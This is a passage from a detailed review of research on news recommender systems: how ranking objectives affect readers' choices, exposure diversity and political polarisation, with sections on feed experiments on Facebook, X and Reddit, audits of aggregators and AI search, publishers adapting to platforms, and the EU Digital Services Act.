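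Position strongly affected whether people opened a story. They chose the top-left story 31 per cent of the time and the bottom-right story 8 per cent of the time. The average participant made 88 choices, so they would open a given kind of story about 27 times if it always appeared first and seven times if it always appeared last. On phones, people chose the top story more than half the time. However, they seldom opened stories on topics that did not interest them at all, even near the top.

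Readers may accept a wider range of viewpoints if the subject already interests them. *Operationalizing Framing to Support Multiperspective Recommendations of Opinion Pieces* (2021), by Mulder, Inel and colleagues, reports a test with 2,076 users of Blendle, a Dutch news aggregator. The system built each list with a method that can balance relevance against difference from the articles already chosen, but in the test it considered only relevance for half the users and only variety of viewpoint for the others. Mulder and colleagues concluded that people were willing to read the varied recommendations, and that how the articles were presented significantly affected whether they did. But the test included only people who had clicked on at least four recommendations in the previous two weeks, so less active readers might respond differently.

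Asking readers how varied a service seems is a poor way to measure its variety. Loecherbach and colleagues found practically no correlation between perceived variety and either the variety offered (0.02) or the variety read (−0.01). In the experiment by Kasangu and colleagues, the two groups also rated the variety of their feeds almost identically, at 3.80 and 3.82 out of 5. However, those feeds differed in how closely they matched a person's past choices, and a feed of unfamiliar articles does not necessarily cover a wider range of topics.

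### POPROX and the problem of paid readers

Most of these studies paid their participants, and several required them to click, which makes it hard to observe whether readers would ignore unwelcome news or stop using the service. POPROX, the Associated Press newsletter run by Higley and colleagues, avoids part of this problem. Since January 2025 it has gone out daily to unpaid subscribers who have agreed to take part in research. Other researchers can test their recommenders on these subscribers without recruiting anyone, and can track the same people before, during and after a change.

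Higley and colleagues expected to build the service largely from published methods, but found that much of what they needed was missing. For example, they wanted to let subscribers state their interests, as commercial news services commonly do. They found no news recommendation research that used such statements to choose articles, so they improvised a method. Subscribers rate 14 topics from "Not at all interested" to "Very interested", and the software treats a description of each topic as if it were a headline the person had clicked on. It calculates interest and disinterest separately and subtracts one from the other. The team still doesn't know how much weight these ratings should have compared with clicks.

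Earlier research also offered little help with combining top news chosen for all readers with a personal selection. The Associated Press supplies a list of top stories for each subject but no overall list for the day, so the newsletter is a single personalised ranking. Higley and colleagues acknowledge that this could create filter bubbles, though the small number of stories on any subject may limit them. They also found that methods for improving diversity and fairness often reorder the same final list, so they are hard to combine.

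They found little or no published work on how users' experience of a recommender changes over time, including how long a change takes to have an effect and how long the effect lasts. Researchers therefore cannot tell whether 48 hours or five weeks is long enough, and a study that finds no change in attitudes may have ended too soon.

Many people who get newsletters read only the headlines, so click logs miss some of the news they take in. POPROX therefore sends its unpaid subscribers a short weekly survey, but very few answer it. The team is considering offering an incentive for completing the surveys, though this might bring back some of the problems of paid participation.

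## Experiments that change the ranking of social media feeds

A quarter of American adults call social media their main source of news, and half get news there at least sometimes, according to survey figures cited in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). Platforms rank their feeds largely by predicted engagement, so researchers can test the effects of that objective by changing the ranking.

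These experiments also measure polarisation itself, which tests on newspaper sites rarely do. Researchers usually measure it with a feeling thermometer, on which people rate each party's supporters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Someone who gives their own side 75 and the other side 35 has a gap of 40 degrees, which was about average in the largest recent experiment.

### What people click on and what they say they want

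Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report. A recommender that learns from clicks relies on revealed preferences and can infer them wrongly. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, points out that someone may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they are checking whether it is true. The watch time is the same in all three cases. People also click quickly and out of habit, so their clicks can come from impulses they would not endorse on reflection.

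Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, measured how far the two kinds of preference diverge on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. For each one, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement algorithm had selected and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

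Overall, people wanted the tweets the algorithm chose slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. (A standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one answer and the average.) But among political tweets, they wanted the algorithm's choices less, by 0.18 standard deviations, and those choices were much angrier, by 0.75. The algorithm's selection contained more hostility towards political opponents, and people said it left them feeling worse about the other side. They answered straight after reading each tweet, so these feelings may not have lasted.

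Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets, about 20 per person. They gave each tweet 1 point if the person wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, but almost all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents were about as common as in Twitter's feed. Ranking by stated preferences can therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided.

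The team avoided much of this problem by putting the less hostile tweets first when several had the same score, instead of choosing among them at random. This sharply reduced hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the reader's own side. The pool of tweets was tiny, though, and Twitter's algorithm had picked about half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets from opponents. A platform could choose from many more tweets, but it would have to predict most stated preferences, because people answer surveys far less often than they click.

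### Feeds that take instructions

Several platforms now let users state their preferences directly. In October 2026, Facebook announced controls that let users describe their interests in their own words. Threads lets people use a public post to tell its algorithm what they want to see, and Instagram and TikTok offer topic controls. But Facebook combines users' instructions with the signals it already uses, so it is unclear what happens when someone asks for less of a subject and then clicks on it. TikTok acknowledges that its topic controls do not remove a subject entirely.

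MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky, lets users set weights that newsrooms and platforms usually set for them. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes sliders for how engaging, constructive and political the posts should be. Users can also adjust how much comes from accounts they follow and how much from popular posts elsewhere. MySky has more than 60,000 daily users.

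There is little direct evidence on how any of these tools affects polarisation. Trattner proposes testing whether an excluded topic stays out of the feed for as long as the user asked, but adds that this would not show that resetting a feed cures polarisation. The results of Milli and colleagues suggest that feeds that follow users' instructions could become calmer while showing less from the other political side. The tools also do nothing for people who never open the settings.

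### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta ran several experiments together, under an agreement that Meta could not block the results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) reports one of them, an unusually direct test of the filter bubble hypothesis on 23,377 users over three months. For about half of these users, Facebook moved down everything from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's political leaning.

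The share of posts from like-minded sources fell from 53.7 to 36.2 per cent. The share from the other side rose from 20.7 to 27.9 per cent, and posts from sources with no clear leaning made up the rest of the difference. None of the eight main political attitudes, which included affective polarisation, how extreme people's views were and how they rated the candidates, changed measurably. People clicked on, liked or shared a higher proportion of the like-minded posts they still saw.

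Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on each attitude. They calculated that their sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.019 on affective polarisation. This is good evidence that three months with fewer like-minded sources does little to reduce hostility between parties.

The experiment is weaker evidence about news, because people saw so little news on Facebook. News made up 6.7 per cent of what the median American user saw, and 47 per cent of the median user's news came from like-minded sources. If a user with those shares viewed 267 posts a day, the control group's average, about 18 would be news and eight of those would come from like-minded sources. Cutting those eight by a third would remove only about three posts a day.

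In a second experiment from the same project, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranking on Facebook and Instagram with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. People spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. Polarisation in their opinions and in their feelings about the parties did not change significantly over three months. A chronological feed removes the engagement objective without adding an editorial one, so the experiment could not show what a ranking designed to reduce hostility would do.

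### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed a feed based on the content of posts instead of their source. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The team targeted posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes, about a tenth of participants' feeds.

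The experiment ran on X for ten days in the summer of 2024, with 1,256 participants. A browser extension left all their feeds unchanged for the first three days. Over the next week, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some people in a group of 727. In a separate group of 529, it added extra hostile posts that matched the reader's politics to some people's feeds. It changed nothing for the other people in each group.

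People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group did (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so either effect could be very small. But chance is a less likely explanation for the pair, because opposite changes to the feed produced opposite changes in feeling.

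In surveys inside the feed, participants shown fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, while those shown extra ones reported more of both. These differences had disappeared by the final survey, the day after the experiment. The team did not test whether the increased warmth towards the other party lasted longer.

Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on engagement and expect any real effect to be small. However, people who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15 per cent of posts, about a sixth less than the 4.96 per cent in the control group. The difference could be due to chance, but a company that depends on engagement would want a larger test before dismissing it.

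### The Prosocial Ranking Challenge

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit at once. Three came from a competition they held for rankings that might improve relations between political groups, and two were their own. Their browser extension changed what people saw from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included the US presidential election. The sample consisted of 9,386 people who kept the extension for at least a week, including 2,729 in a control group that saw each platform's usual ranking.

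The table shows each ranking's effect on an index of affective polarisation, in standard deviations, with 95 per cent intervals calculated from the team's standard errors. The index combines the thermometer gap with how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. A negative number means less polarisation.

| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Add News | Inserted posts from reliable news outlets | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) |
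| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Moved up posts showing compassion, curiosity or reasoning and moved down insults and outrage | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political posts with ones that defy party stereotypes, such as a conservative praising a Democrat | −0.020 (−0.057 to 0.017) |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up the compassionate, curious or reasoned posts only | −0.015 (−0.052 to 0.022) |
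| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties to value | −0.011 (−0.046 to 0.024) |

Pooling all five rankings, as the team had planned in advance, gives a reduction of 0.027 standard deviations, with an interval from just above zero to 0.05. Only Add News and the ranking that also moved toxic posts down had significant effects on their own. But the intervals overlap so much that the experiment cannot show which ranking works best.

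The team also reports that the thermometer gap narrowed by 1.5 degrees from about 40, which it equates to two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. This result is less certain than the one for the index, since its 95 per cent interval runs from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1. Warmer feelings towards the other party and cooler feelings towards people's own contributed about equally to the change on the index. Support for partisan violence and empathy with the other side did not change significantly.

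Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 2.1 degrees measures only warmth towards the other party, while the 1.5 degrees combines feelings towards both parties. If the Challenge's thermometer result splits between the parties in the same proportions as its index, warmth towards the other party rose by only about 0.7 degrees.

The Challenge lasted much longer, however. Its final survey took place in January 2025, three to four months after most of the changes began, so the effect was probably not just a reaction to novelty. Only 3,739 people answered that survey, but people with altered feeds were no more likely to drop out than the control group.

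### What adding news did

Add News is the ranking most relevant to newsrooms. Its designers chose 95 outlets that two rating services, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, both list as highly reliable. They took a quarter of the posts from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. For each participant, the software sampled 50 posts from recent feeds and found the five news posts most similar to each one. It then inserted the news posts that appeared most often among these matches, so somebody whose feed was full of posts about wildfires would get reporting about wildfires. The software removed no posts, and the added news could make up at most 15 per cent of the posts a person saw in a day.

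The extra news did not measurably improve people's knowledge of the news compared with the control group. Each survey tested this by listing five recent political headlines, some altered to be false, and asking which events had really happened. The Add News group also reported somewhat worse experiences on social media, by 0.068 standard deviations, the largest decline for any of the five rankings. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news may upset people, or that the new posts displaced ones they valued.

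Displacement might also explain the fall in polarisation. Whatever the added posts contained, a person who scrolled past 100 posts would see up to 15 fewer of the platform's own choices, some of which would have been hostile. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the news itself. That would require another group whose feeds had the same number of added posts on a harmless subject such as gardening.

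An earlier experiment (Levy, 2021) gives some reason to think that the news itself matters. According to Stray and colleagues, Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the other side, which narrowed the thermometer gap by 0.96 degrees. Add News worked somewhat differently. Its pool of outlets was balanced, but the software matched posts to each person's feed without preserving that balance, so some people may have received little news from the other side.

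### What the five rankings did to engagement

Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform can reduce polarisation without necessarily losing engagement. In their pooled results, time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.20 minutes, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes from an average of about three minutes a day. The rise on X is surprising because it should be hard to get more engagement than a ranking designed for it.

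These pooled figures probably describe only part of the experiment. They match the combined figures for the two bridging rankings almost exactly, while a simple average of the five separate effects on X is only 0.13 minutes. This is probably because the statistical model compares people with the same start date, and the team gave most of the control group the bridging rankings' start date, about a month before the other three rankings began.

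The separate results are therefore more informative. The ranking that moved toxic posts down raised time on X by 0.48 minutes a day and lowered time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes. Add News lowered time on Facebook by 0.38 minutes, and its 0.19-minute increase on X could be due to chance. Diverse Approval, which did least to reduce polarisation, lowered time on X by half a minute. Whether a less polarising feed reduces engagement seems to depend on the platform and the ranking, and nobody has explained the difference between Facebook and X.

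### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active American X users to one of the two feeds the platform offered, algorithmic or chronological, for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed, so the experiment tested both switching the algorithm off and switching it on.

As in the 2020 experiments, switching the algorithm off changed none of the political attitudes measured. Switching it on moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index (95 per cent interval 0.04 to 0.21). For example, people who switched to the algorithm were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, than those who stayed with the chronological feed. Neither switch changed affective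 polarisation.

The accounts people followed may explain this. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and people who switched to it were more likely to start following such accounts. Those accounts would stay in the feed if the person later returned to chronological order. Gauthier and colleagues checked this in the chronological feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithm. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. This is a feedback loop in which recommendations affect whom people follow, and those choices still affect the feed after the algorithm is switched off.

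One weakness of the comparison is that people who had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment may differ from everyone else in ways that affect how they react to the algorithm. The team adjusted for age, education and other known characteristics, but could not adjust for traits such as a wish for control.

The shift also appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed, but the sample was too small to test this difference reliably. If the pattern is real, the two sides' opinions moved further apart even though their feelings about each other did not. The main result still shows that a study measuring only affective polarisation can miss a political effect.

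### Why some changes moved attitudes and others did not

The most convincing explanation is that the experiments changed different kinds of content. When Nyhan and colleagues reduced posts from like-minded sources, the share of uncivil posts fell by only about a tenth, from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of what people saw. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to hostile posts by 91 per cent. The two teams defined hostility differently, but the gap is very large. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the Challenge team's summary of its results, also attributes the difference between its findings and those of the 2020 studies to the algorithms tested. A post from the other side can be a calm argument or a sneer, so seeing more posts from opponents may reduce polarisation or increase it.

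The participants also differed. Piccardi and colleagues included only people whose feeds contained a minimum amount of politics, and on average politics and social issues made up 32 per cent of what these participants saw. In 2020, political posts made up 6.9 per cent of the median American's Facebook feed. An effect on people who see a lot of politics could be hard to detect in the wider population.

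A third explanation is that a few months with a different feed cannot reverse the effects of years with the old one. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that recommendations may have shaped whom a person follows, and that temporarily ranking like-minded posts lower leaves those connections in place. A chronological feed also still contains posts that other people found through the algorithm and shared. The X experiment supports this explanation for opinions, but not for affective polarisation, which also did not change when the algorithm was switched on.

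Small samples and selective reporting could produce the same mixed results, but the larger studies make this less likely. The teams registered their main analyses in advance, and all five of the Challenge's estimates point towards less polarisation, but its pooled interval almost reaches zero. The team expects larger effects if a platform adopts these rankings, because the extension could not change feeds on phones and because less polarised people tend to share posts that are less polarising. No experiment has yet tested this prediction by changing the feed for a whole platform.

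### From strangers' posts to edited news

A newspaper would probably get smaller effects from the same kind of re-ranking. The most successful changes worked at least partly by hiding insults, outrage and contempt for the other party, and an edited news site publishes much less of these. It still publishes angry columns and reports of politicians attacking one another, which a ranking based on clicks might favour. But none of these experiments compared two ways of ranking the same news articles. Add News compared feeds with and without extra news, so it supports giving people more reliable news but doesn't show how a newspaper should rank its own articles.

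The way X's algorithm affected opinions may not carry over to newspapers either, because it depended on people following activists, whereas a newspaper's recommender chooses from articles its own editors have approved. Like the accounts people follow on X, a reader's click history could preserve the effects of earlier recommendations, but it no longer has any influence once the site returns to an order set by editors.

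Social media ranking may affect news most by determining how much of it people see. In the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected, news outlets supplied 26.7 per cent of posts in chronological order but 11.3 per cent under X's algorithm, while political activists' share rose from 21.5 to 27.3 per cent. A publisher could therefore produce balanced coverage and still lose much of its audience on X to activists.

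A direct test for newspapers would randomly assign readers to a click-based or an editorial ranking of the same articles and survey their views of the other party several months later. It would need many readers, because the Challenge needed thousands of survey answers to detect its small effect, far more than the studies of Swiss and German news apps collected. Aftenposten's test had enough readers but recorded only what they saw and read.

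## Observation of live news systems and of publishers that adapt to them

Researchers can also study a recommender without changing it, by analysing its logs or recording what it displays. They can follow a live system this way for months or years, long enough to detect slow changes such as publishers altering what they produce. But this seldom isolates the effect of the recommender's objective. For example, when an organisation ranks some articles by expected subscriptions and has editors rank others, the two groups usually also differ in their position on the page and in the pool of articles they were drawn from.

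### Editors and a subscription algorithm at VG

VG's front page mixes paywalled articles picked by editors with others that its algorithm ranks by expected subscriptions. Klimashevskaia and colleagues compared the editors' choices with the algorithm's for June 2023, using data on 272 paywalled soft-news articles and more than 50,000 users. They left out free hard news, which the algorithm doesn't select.

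| | Editors | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index of displays | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| Average popularity | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Topic entropy | 1.02 | 1.09 |
| Mismatch with readers' usual topics | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Mismatch with how mainstream readers' choices are | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Click-through rate | 0.02 | 0.03 |

A Gini index of 0.83 would result if 17 per cent of the articles shared all the displays equally, and an index of 0.46 if 54 per cent did. The algorithm therefore spread exposure much more widely, though this may have little to do with subscriptions. Editors' picks are the same for everyone, whereas the algorithm chooses different articles for different readers and drops those a reader keeps ignoring.

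Popularity is the rescaled number of clicks an article received that month. The algorithm's picks were less popular, but an article that editors show to everybody also has more chances to be clicked.

Entropy measures how evenly the displayed articles covered four topics: consumer affairs, general news, sport and celebrities. If the team used natural logarithms, the maximum is 1.39, and the editors' score is equivalent to 2.8 equally common topics and the algorithm's to 3.0. The algorithm, which was built to sell subscriptions, therefore offered about as varied a mix of topics as the editors did, at least within soft news.

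Because the click-through rates are rounded, the true figures could be nearly identical (2.49 and 2.51 per cent) or differ by a factor of more than two (1.51 and 3.49 per cent).

These comparisons aren't causal, because the editors' and the algorithm's selections differed in position and in the pool of articles available. Editors control the top of the page, although the first three rows normally hold only free news, which the analysis excluded, and Klimashevskaia and colleagues think position matters little further down. The algorithm cannot pick articles the editors have already placed, and editors sometimes get early access to stories that are likely to be popular. The Aftenposten test used random assignment, which removes such differences, and Holzleitner and colleagues also found that personalisation spread exposure more evenly. The VG study doesn't report subscriptions, so it can't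 show whether the algorithm achieved its objective.

### An earlier comparison on one pool of articles

Möller, Trilling and colleagues (2018), in *Do not blame it on the algorithm*, avoided the problem of different article pools. They took 1,000 articles that the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant published during one week in 2016, each with three recommendations that editors had chosen to appear beside it. They then simulated what six other methods would have recommended from a pool of 21,973 articles. Two of these methods used the reading histories of 500 people.

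They then measured the difference in topic between each recommended article and the article beside it. The average distance was 91 for the editors' recommendations and 116 for collaborative filtering based on a person's whole reading history, about the same as the 115 for random selection. The other four methods scored between 90 and 96. This was early evidence that personalisation need not narrow the range of topics a newspaper offers.

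The editors set a low standard, though, because they may have deliberately chosen follow-ups to the story somebody was reading. The study also didn't measure viewpoints, and it had no feedback loop because nobody clicked on the simulated recommendations. Möller and colleagues warned that less common subjects were already underrepresented and would become more so if a system kept learning from readers' selections.

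### How much reading passes through the recommender

A recommender may influence only a small part of what people read. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) examined a mobile news app's logs from January to June 2026. The logs contained 11,440 clicks by readers for whom the app had also logged a list of recommendations that day. Only 11.3 per cent of these clicks went to an article on the reader's list. Random lists drawn from all the articles the app recommended that day would be expected to give 9.1 per cent. About two-thirds of all clicks came through headline sections. The logs do not show whether a list came before or after a click, so the recommender may have prompted fewer clicks than the 11.3 per cent suggests.

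The recommendations looked far more varied than what people read. The largest category supplied 37 per cent of recommended articles but 69 per cent of clicks. Part of this gap arises because five opened articles cannot cover as many subjects as 100 recommended ones. Park corrected for this by randomly sampling as many of each person's recommendations as they had opened articles. Among readers with at least five clicks, this reduced the average gap in entropy, a measure of variety on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.29 to 0.03.

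Among the 251 readers with the fullest records, clicks were still more concentrated than recommendations, by 0.08 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. Readers' tastes or the headline sections could explain this difference, but it is impossible to separate the two using the logs.

### Audits of aggregators and search

Outsiders without access to logs can record what an aggregator displays. AllSides, an American company that rates the political leaning of news outlets, checked 218 articles in the non-personalised sections of Google News over two weeks in November 2025. *Google News Bias in 2026* (2026) reports that 73 per cent came from outlets AllSides rates as left or leaning left, 25 per cent from the centre and 1 per cent from the right. In 2022, 61 per cent came from the left and 3 per cent from the right. AllSides cautions that some of its ratings have changed. The two changes it describes,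 for The Guardian and the Associated Press, were from "lean left" to "left", so they cannot explain the rise in the combined figure, although newly rated outlets might.

AllSides found a similar tilt in Apple News, at roughly 50 per cent left and 2 per cent right, according to The European Conservative's *Study Finds Big Tech News Feeds Tilt Heavily Left*. The Media Research Center, a conservative campaign group, counted the top 20 stories in Apple News each morning in February 2026. Of the 530 stories from outlets with an AllSides rating, 400 came from the left and eight from the right, according to NewsBusters' *Apple News After Viral MRC Study, Ups Right-Leaning Outlets Inclusion*.

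These counts are poor evidence of the aggregators' objectives. They lack a baseline because nobody recorded the leaning of all the articles the aggregators could have chosen. The outlets that appeared most often on Google News were The New York Times, CNN, the BBC, Reuters and The Washington Post, so a preference for large newsrooms could produce the same result as a political preference. An outlet's rating is also a weak guide to the leaning of any one article, such as a report on an earthquake. The AllSides audits cannot test for filter bubbles, because they covered sections that do not adapt to the reader.

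Another kind of audit follows a chain of recommendations. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) did this for YouTube's news section during the 2022 French presidential campaign. Over five steps, recommendations shifted from established news organisations towards videos by political figures and creators native to the platform. One of these videos usually led to another of the same type. A viewer's past choices cannot explain this, since the audit started without any viewing history. The system may have learned from what millions of other people watched, but the audit cannot separate that from the supply of videos or from a goal that YouTube had set.

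AI search tools can also concentrate attention. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) found that 20 sources received 67 per cent of the news citations from OpenAI's models, compared with 32 per cent for Google's and 29 per cent for Perplexity's. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) found that language models used less local and less diverse news than search engines did. It measured diversity by comparing the outlets across answers, so a system that cites the same five outlets every time scores 5, however varied each answer looks.

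### Print headlines and Facebook headlines

Audits treat the supply of news as fixed, but publishers can change it to suit a platform. This is hard to prove, because online readers may want different things from print readers. *Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) therefore matched the print and online headlines of the same articles in 11 American newspapers from 2017 to 2024, and linked them to the newspapers' Facebook posts.

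Shen scored each headline's slant by whether its phrases were more typical of Democrats or of Republicans in Congress. In about nine out of ten pairs with different wording, the print and online headlines had the same score, nearly always neutral. When the scores differed, the online headline was more often the slanted one. A neutral print headline became slanted online in 22,562 cases, and a slanted one became neutral in 6,575.

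The scores are crude. In Shen's own example, The New York Times wrote online about a plan to "Repeal the Affordable Care Act" and in print about "Dismantling the Care Act". The online headline scored −7.17, well to the left, and the print one scored 0, although "dismantling" is arguably the more hostile word. The online score probably comes from the law's full name, which an editor might use simply because people search for it.

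To isolate the platform's influence, Shen used Facebook's announcement on 19 July 2022 that it had changed its algorithm to reduce political content. Over the next three weeks, the average post got 27 per cent fewer views than in the three weeks before, but comments and shares per view hardly changed. Shen treats views as a measure of what the algorithm shows and engagement per view as a measure of what readers want. On this interpretation, the algorithm showed the posts less, although readers' demand for them hardly changed.

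Newspapers' headlines changed in the same weeks. With *s* as the slant of the Facebook post and *p* as the slant of the print headline, Shen estimated

|*s* − *p*| = outlet effect + date effect + 0.714|*p*| − 0.304(*after* × |*p*|)

where *after* is 1 following the announcement and 0 before it. For a print headline with a slant of 4 in either direction, the part of the gap that depends on print slant fell from about 2.9 to 1.6. Emotional tone and the number of posts did not change, and other dates chosen at random showed no similar shift.

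Shen concludes that newspapers moderated their framing on social media. But another regression in the paper, which measures the post's slant rather than its distance from print, suggests otherwise for political stories. For the same print headline, the part of the post's slant associated with that headline rose from about 1.4 to 2.5. The posts had been milder than these print headlines and became more like them. This fits Shen's other suggestion, that newspapers put less effort into rewriting political headlines once they expected fewer views. Because the regressions compare stories from the same day, they cannot show whether posts about all stories became less slanted overall. The announcement therefore seems to have changed what newspapers wrote, but the evidence that they became less partisan is weak.

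### Separating the algorithm from the readers

Shen also built a model to estimate how much of the extra online slant came from Facebook. A post's appeal to a reader is

*W* = quality + α(*s* − λ)² − β(*s* − μ)²

where λ is the outlet's usual slant and μ is the reader's own position. A positive α means that people respond to surprises, such as a conservative post from The New York Times, and a positive β means that they prefer posts close to their own views. The probability that someone who sees the post will comment on it or share it is *e*^*W*/(1 + *e*^*W*). Before the 2022 change, Shen estimated α at 0.23 and β at 0.33.

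The algorithm has its own weights for surprise (0.19) and agreement (0.24), plus an extra term for expected engagement, ζ × log(1 + *e*^*W*), with ζ at about 2.2. Shen adds these channels together and concludes that Facebook roughly tripled the reward for slanted posts.

That sum appears to be a mistake. Only about 0.34 per cent of views led to a comment or share, so a small increase in *W* raises the logarithm by only 0.0034 times as much. After multiplication by 2.2, the engagement term adds less than 1 per cent of readers' own preference for slant, compared with the roughly 200 per cent implied by Shen's calculation.

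Shen's simulations of other algorithms do not depend on that sum. Removing the algorithm's own weights on surprise and agreement eliminated 90 per cent of the extra slant that any change could remove, while removing the value it assigned to engagement eliminated 16 per cent. Removing both eliminated all of it. This follows from Shen's estimate that newspapers care about views but not about engagement, so they have no reason to add slant if it no longer wins views.

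If these estimates are right, the pursuit of engagement explains less than half of the incentive. Shen suggests that the rest could reflect errors in how the algorithm learned to predict engagement, but the model infers the algorithm's preferences from its results, so it cannot show what Facebook set the algorithm to maximise. The model also attributes every view to the algorithm, although readers who share a post bring it to more people.

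The result still adds to Germano and colleagues' model of popularity rankings, in which the supply of items is fixed. If publishers also produce more of whatever the ranking favours, the feedback loop could be stronger than the model predicts.

### Changes in topics and formats

Evidence that publishers change their subjects as well as their headlines is less direct. In Shen's data, which include posts by broadcasters and political influencers, news fell from 64 to 57 per cent of Facebook posts after May 2022, while its share of views fell from 61 to 34 per cent. Publishers therefore moved away from news, but by much less than Facebook's distribution did. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) also attributes the loss of visibility to Facebook.

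Many publishers now depend more on Google Discover, a personalised feed on phones. Ponsford (2026) writes in *Google now prioritising Youtube and X over publishers on Discover* that Discover supplied two-thirds of Google's traffic to leading British and American publishers in 2025. But across more than 2,500 news sites, visits from Discover fell by 21 per cent in the year to November 2025 and visits from Google search fell by 33 per cent, according to the University of Oxford.

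One reason is that Google has given publishers less of the feed. Marfeel, an analytics company that Ponsford cites, found that AI summaries designed to promote YouTube videos made up 51 per cent of Discover in the United States, Brazil and Mexico. By June 2026 Google had also begun replacing some publishers' links with AI-written posts, as Tobitt (2026) reports in *Google AI changes could deal further blow to publisher Discover traffic*.

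Press Gazette reports that Discover has been sending American publishers more readers for breaking news, while search traffic to explainers, reviews and similar articles at 15 publishers has fallen by 40 per cent since November 2024. A newsroom that follows these figures would produce more breaking news and fewer explainers, whatever its editors think readers need. In the survey of media managers that the University of Oxford describes, 76 per cent said they planned to try to get their staff to behave more like online creators in 2026. They might have planned this even if no algorithm had changed.

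Platforms can also attract new publishers. Ponsford reports that fraudulent publishers gained tens of millions of clicks from fake stories that Discover promoted. Google has responded by changing what Discover rewards. In February 2026 it announced an update meant to favour local and in-depth articles over clickbait, according to *Google Discover Feb 2026 Core Update Scorecard* (Shehata, 2026). *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover* (Southern, 2026) reports that by December, Discover was also using signals from Google's search engine to filter out low-quality AI content. If the feed now contains fewer such articles, outside auditors will struggle to tell whether Google is hiding them or publishers have stopped making them.

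## What the law requires of a recommender's goals

European law mostly lets whoever runs a recommender choose its objective. Some companies must disclose how they rank content, assess the risks and offer an alternative ranking, but no EU law specifies how varied a private company's news recommendations must be. The main law is the Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, which regulates online platforms and search engines. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's database of legislation, lists it as in force.

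### Why the DSA does not reach a newspaper's front page

Under the DSA, an online platform is a service that stores information at its users' request and passes it on to the public. Social networks do this, whereas a newspaper publishes articles that it has chosen and edited itself. Hosting readers' comments does not necessarily turn a newspaper's whole site into a platform, because the text published by the Council of the European Union gives a newspaper's comment section as an example of a minor feature. The DSA's rules on recommenders therefore apply to Facebook, YouTube and X but not to the front page of a paper like Ekstra Bladet. Aggregators are harder to classify, because their status depends on whether publishers ask the service to store their articles or the service collects them itself.

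Article 27, on disclosure, applies to all online platforms except those run by micro and small businesses. Articles 34, 35 and 38 apply only to "very large" platforms and search engines, which the European Commission designates and which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Peers (2026) reports in *Digital Services Act* that in August 2026 the Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms and ChatGPT as a very large search engine. These extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company, so they start around December 2026 for these three. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules.

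### Disclosing the main parameters

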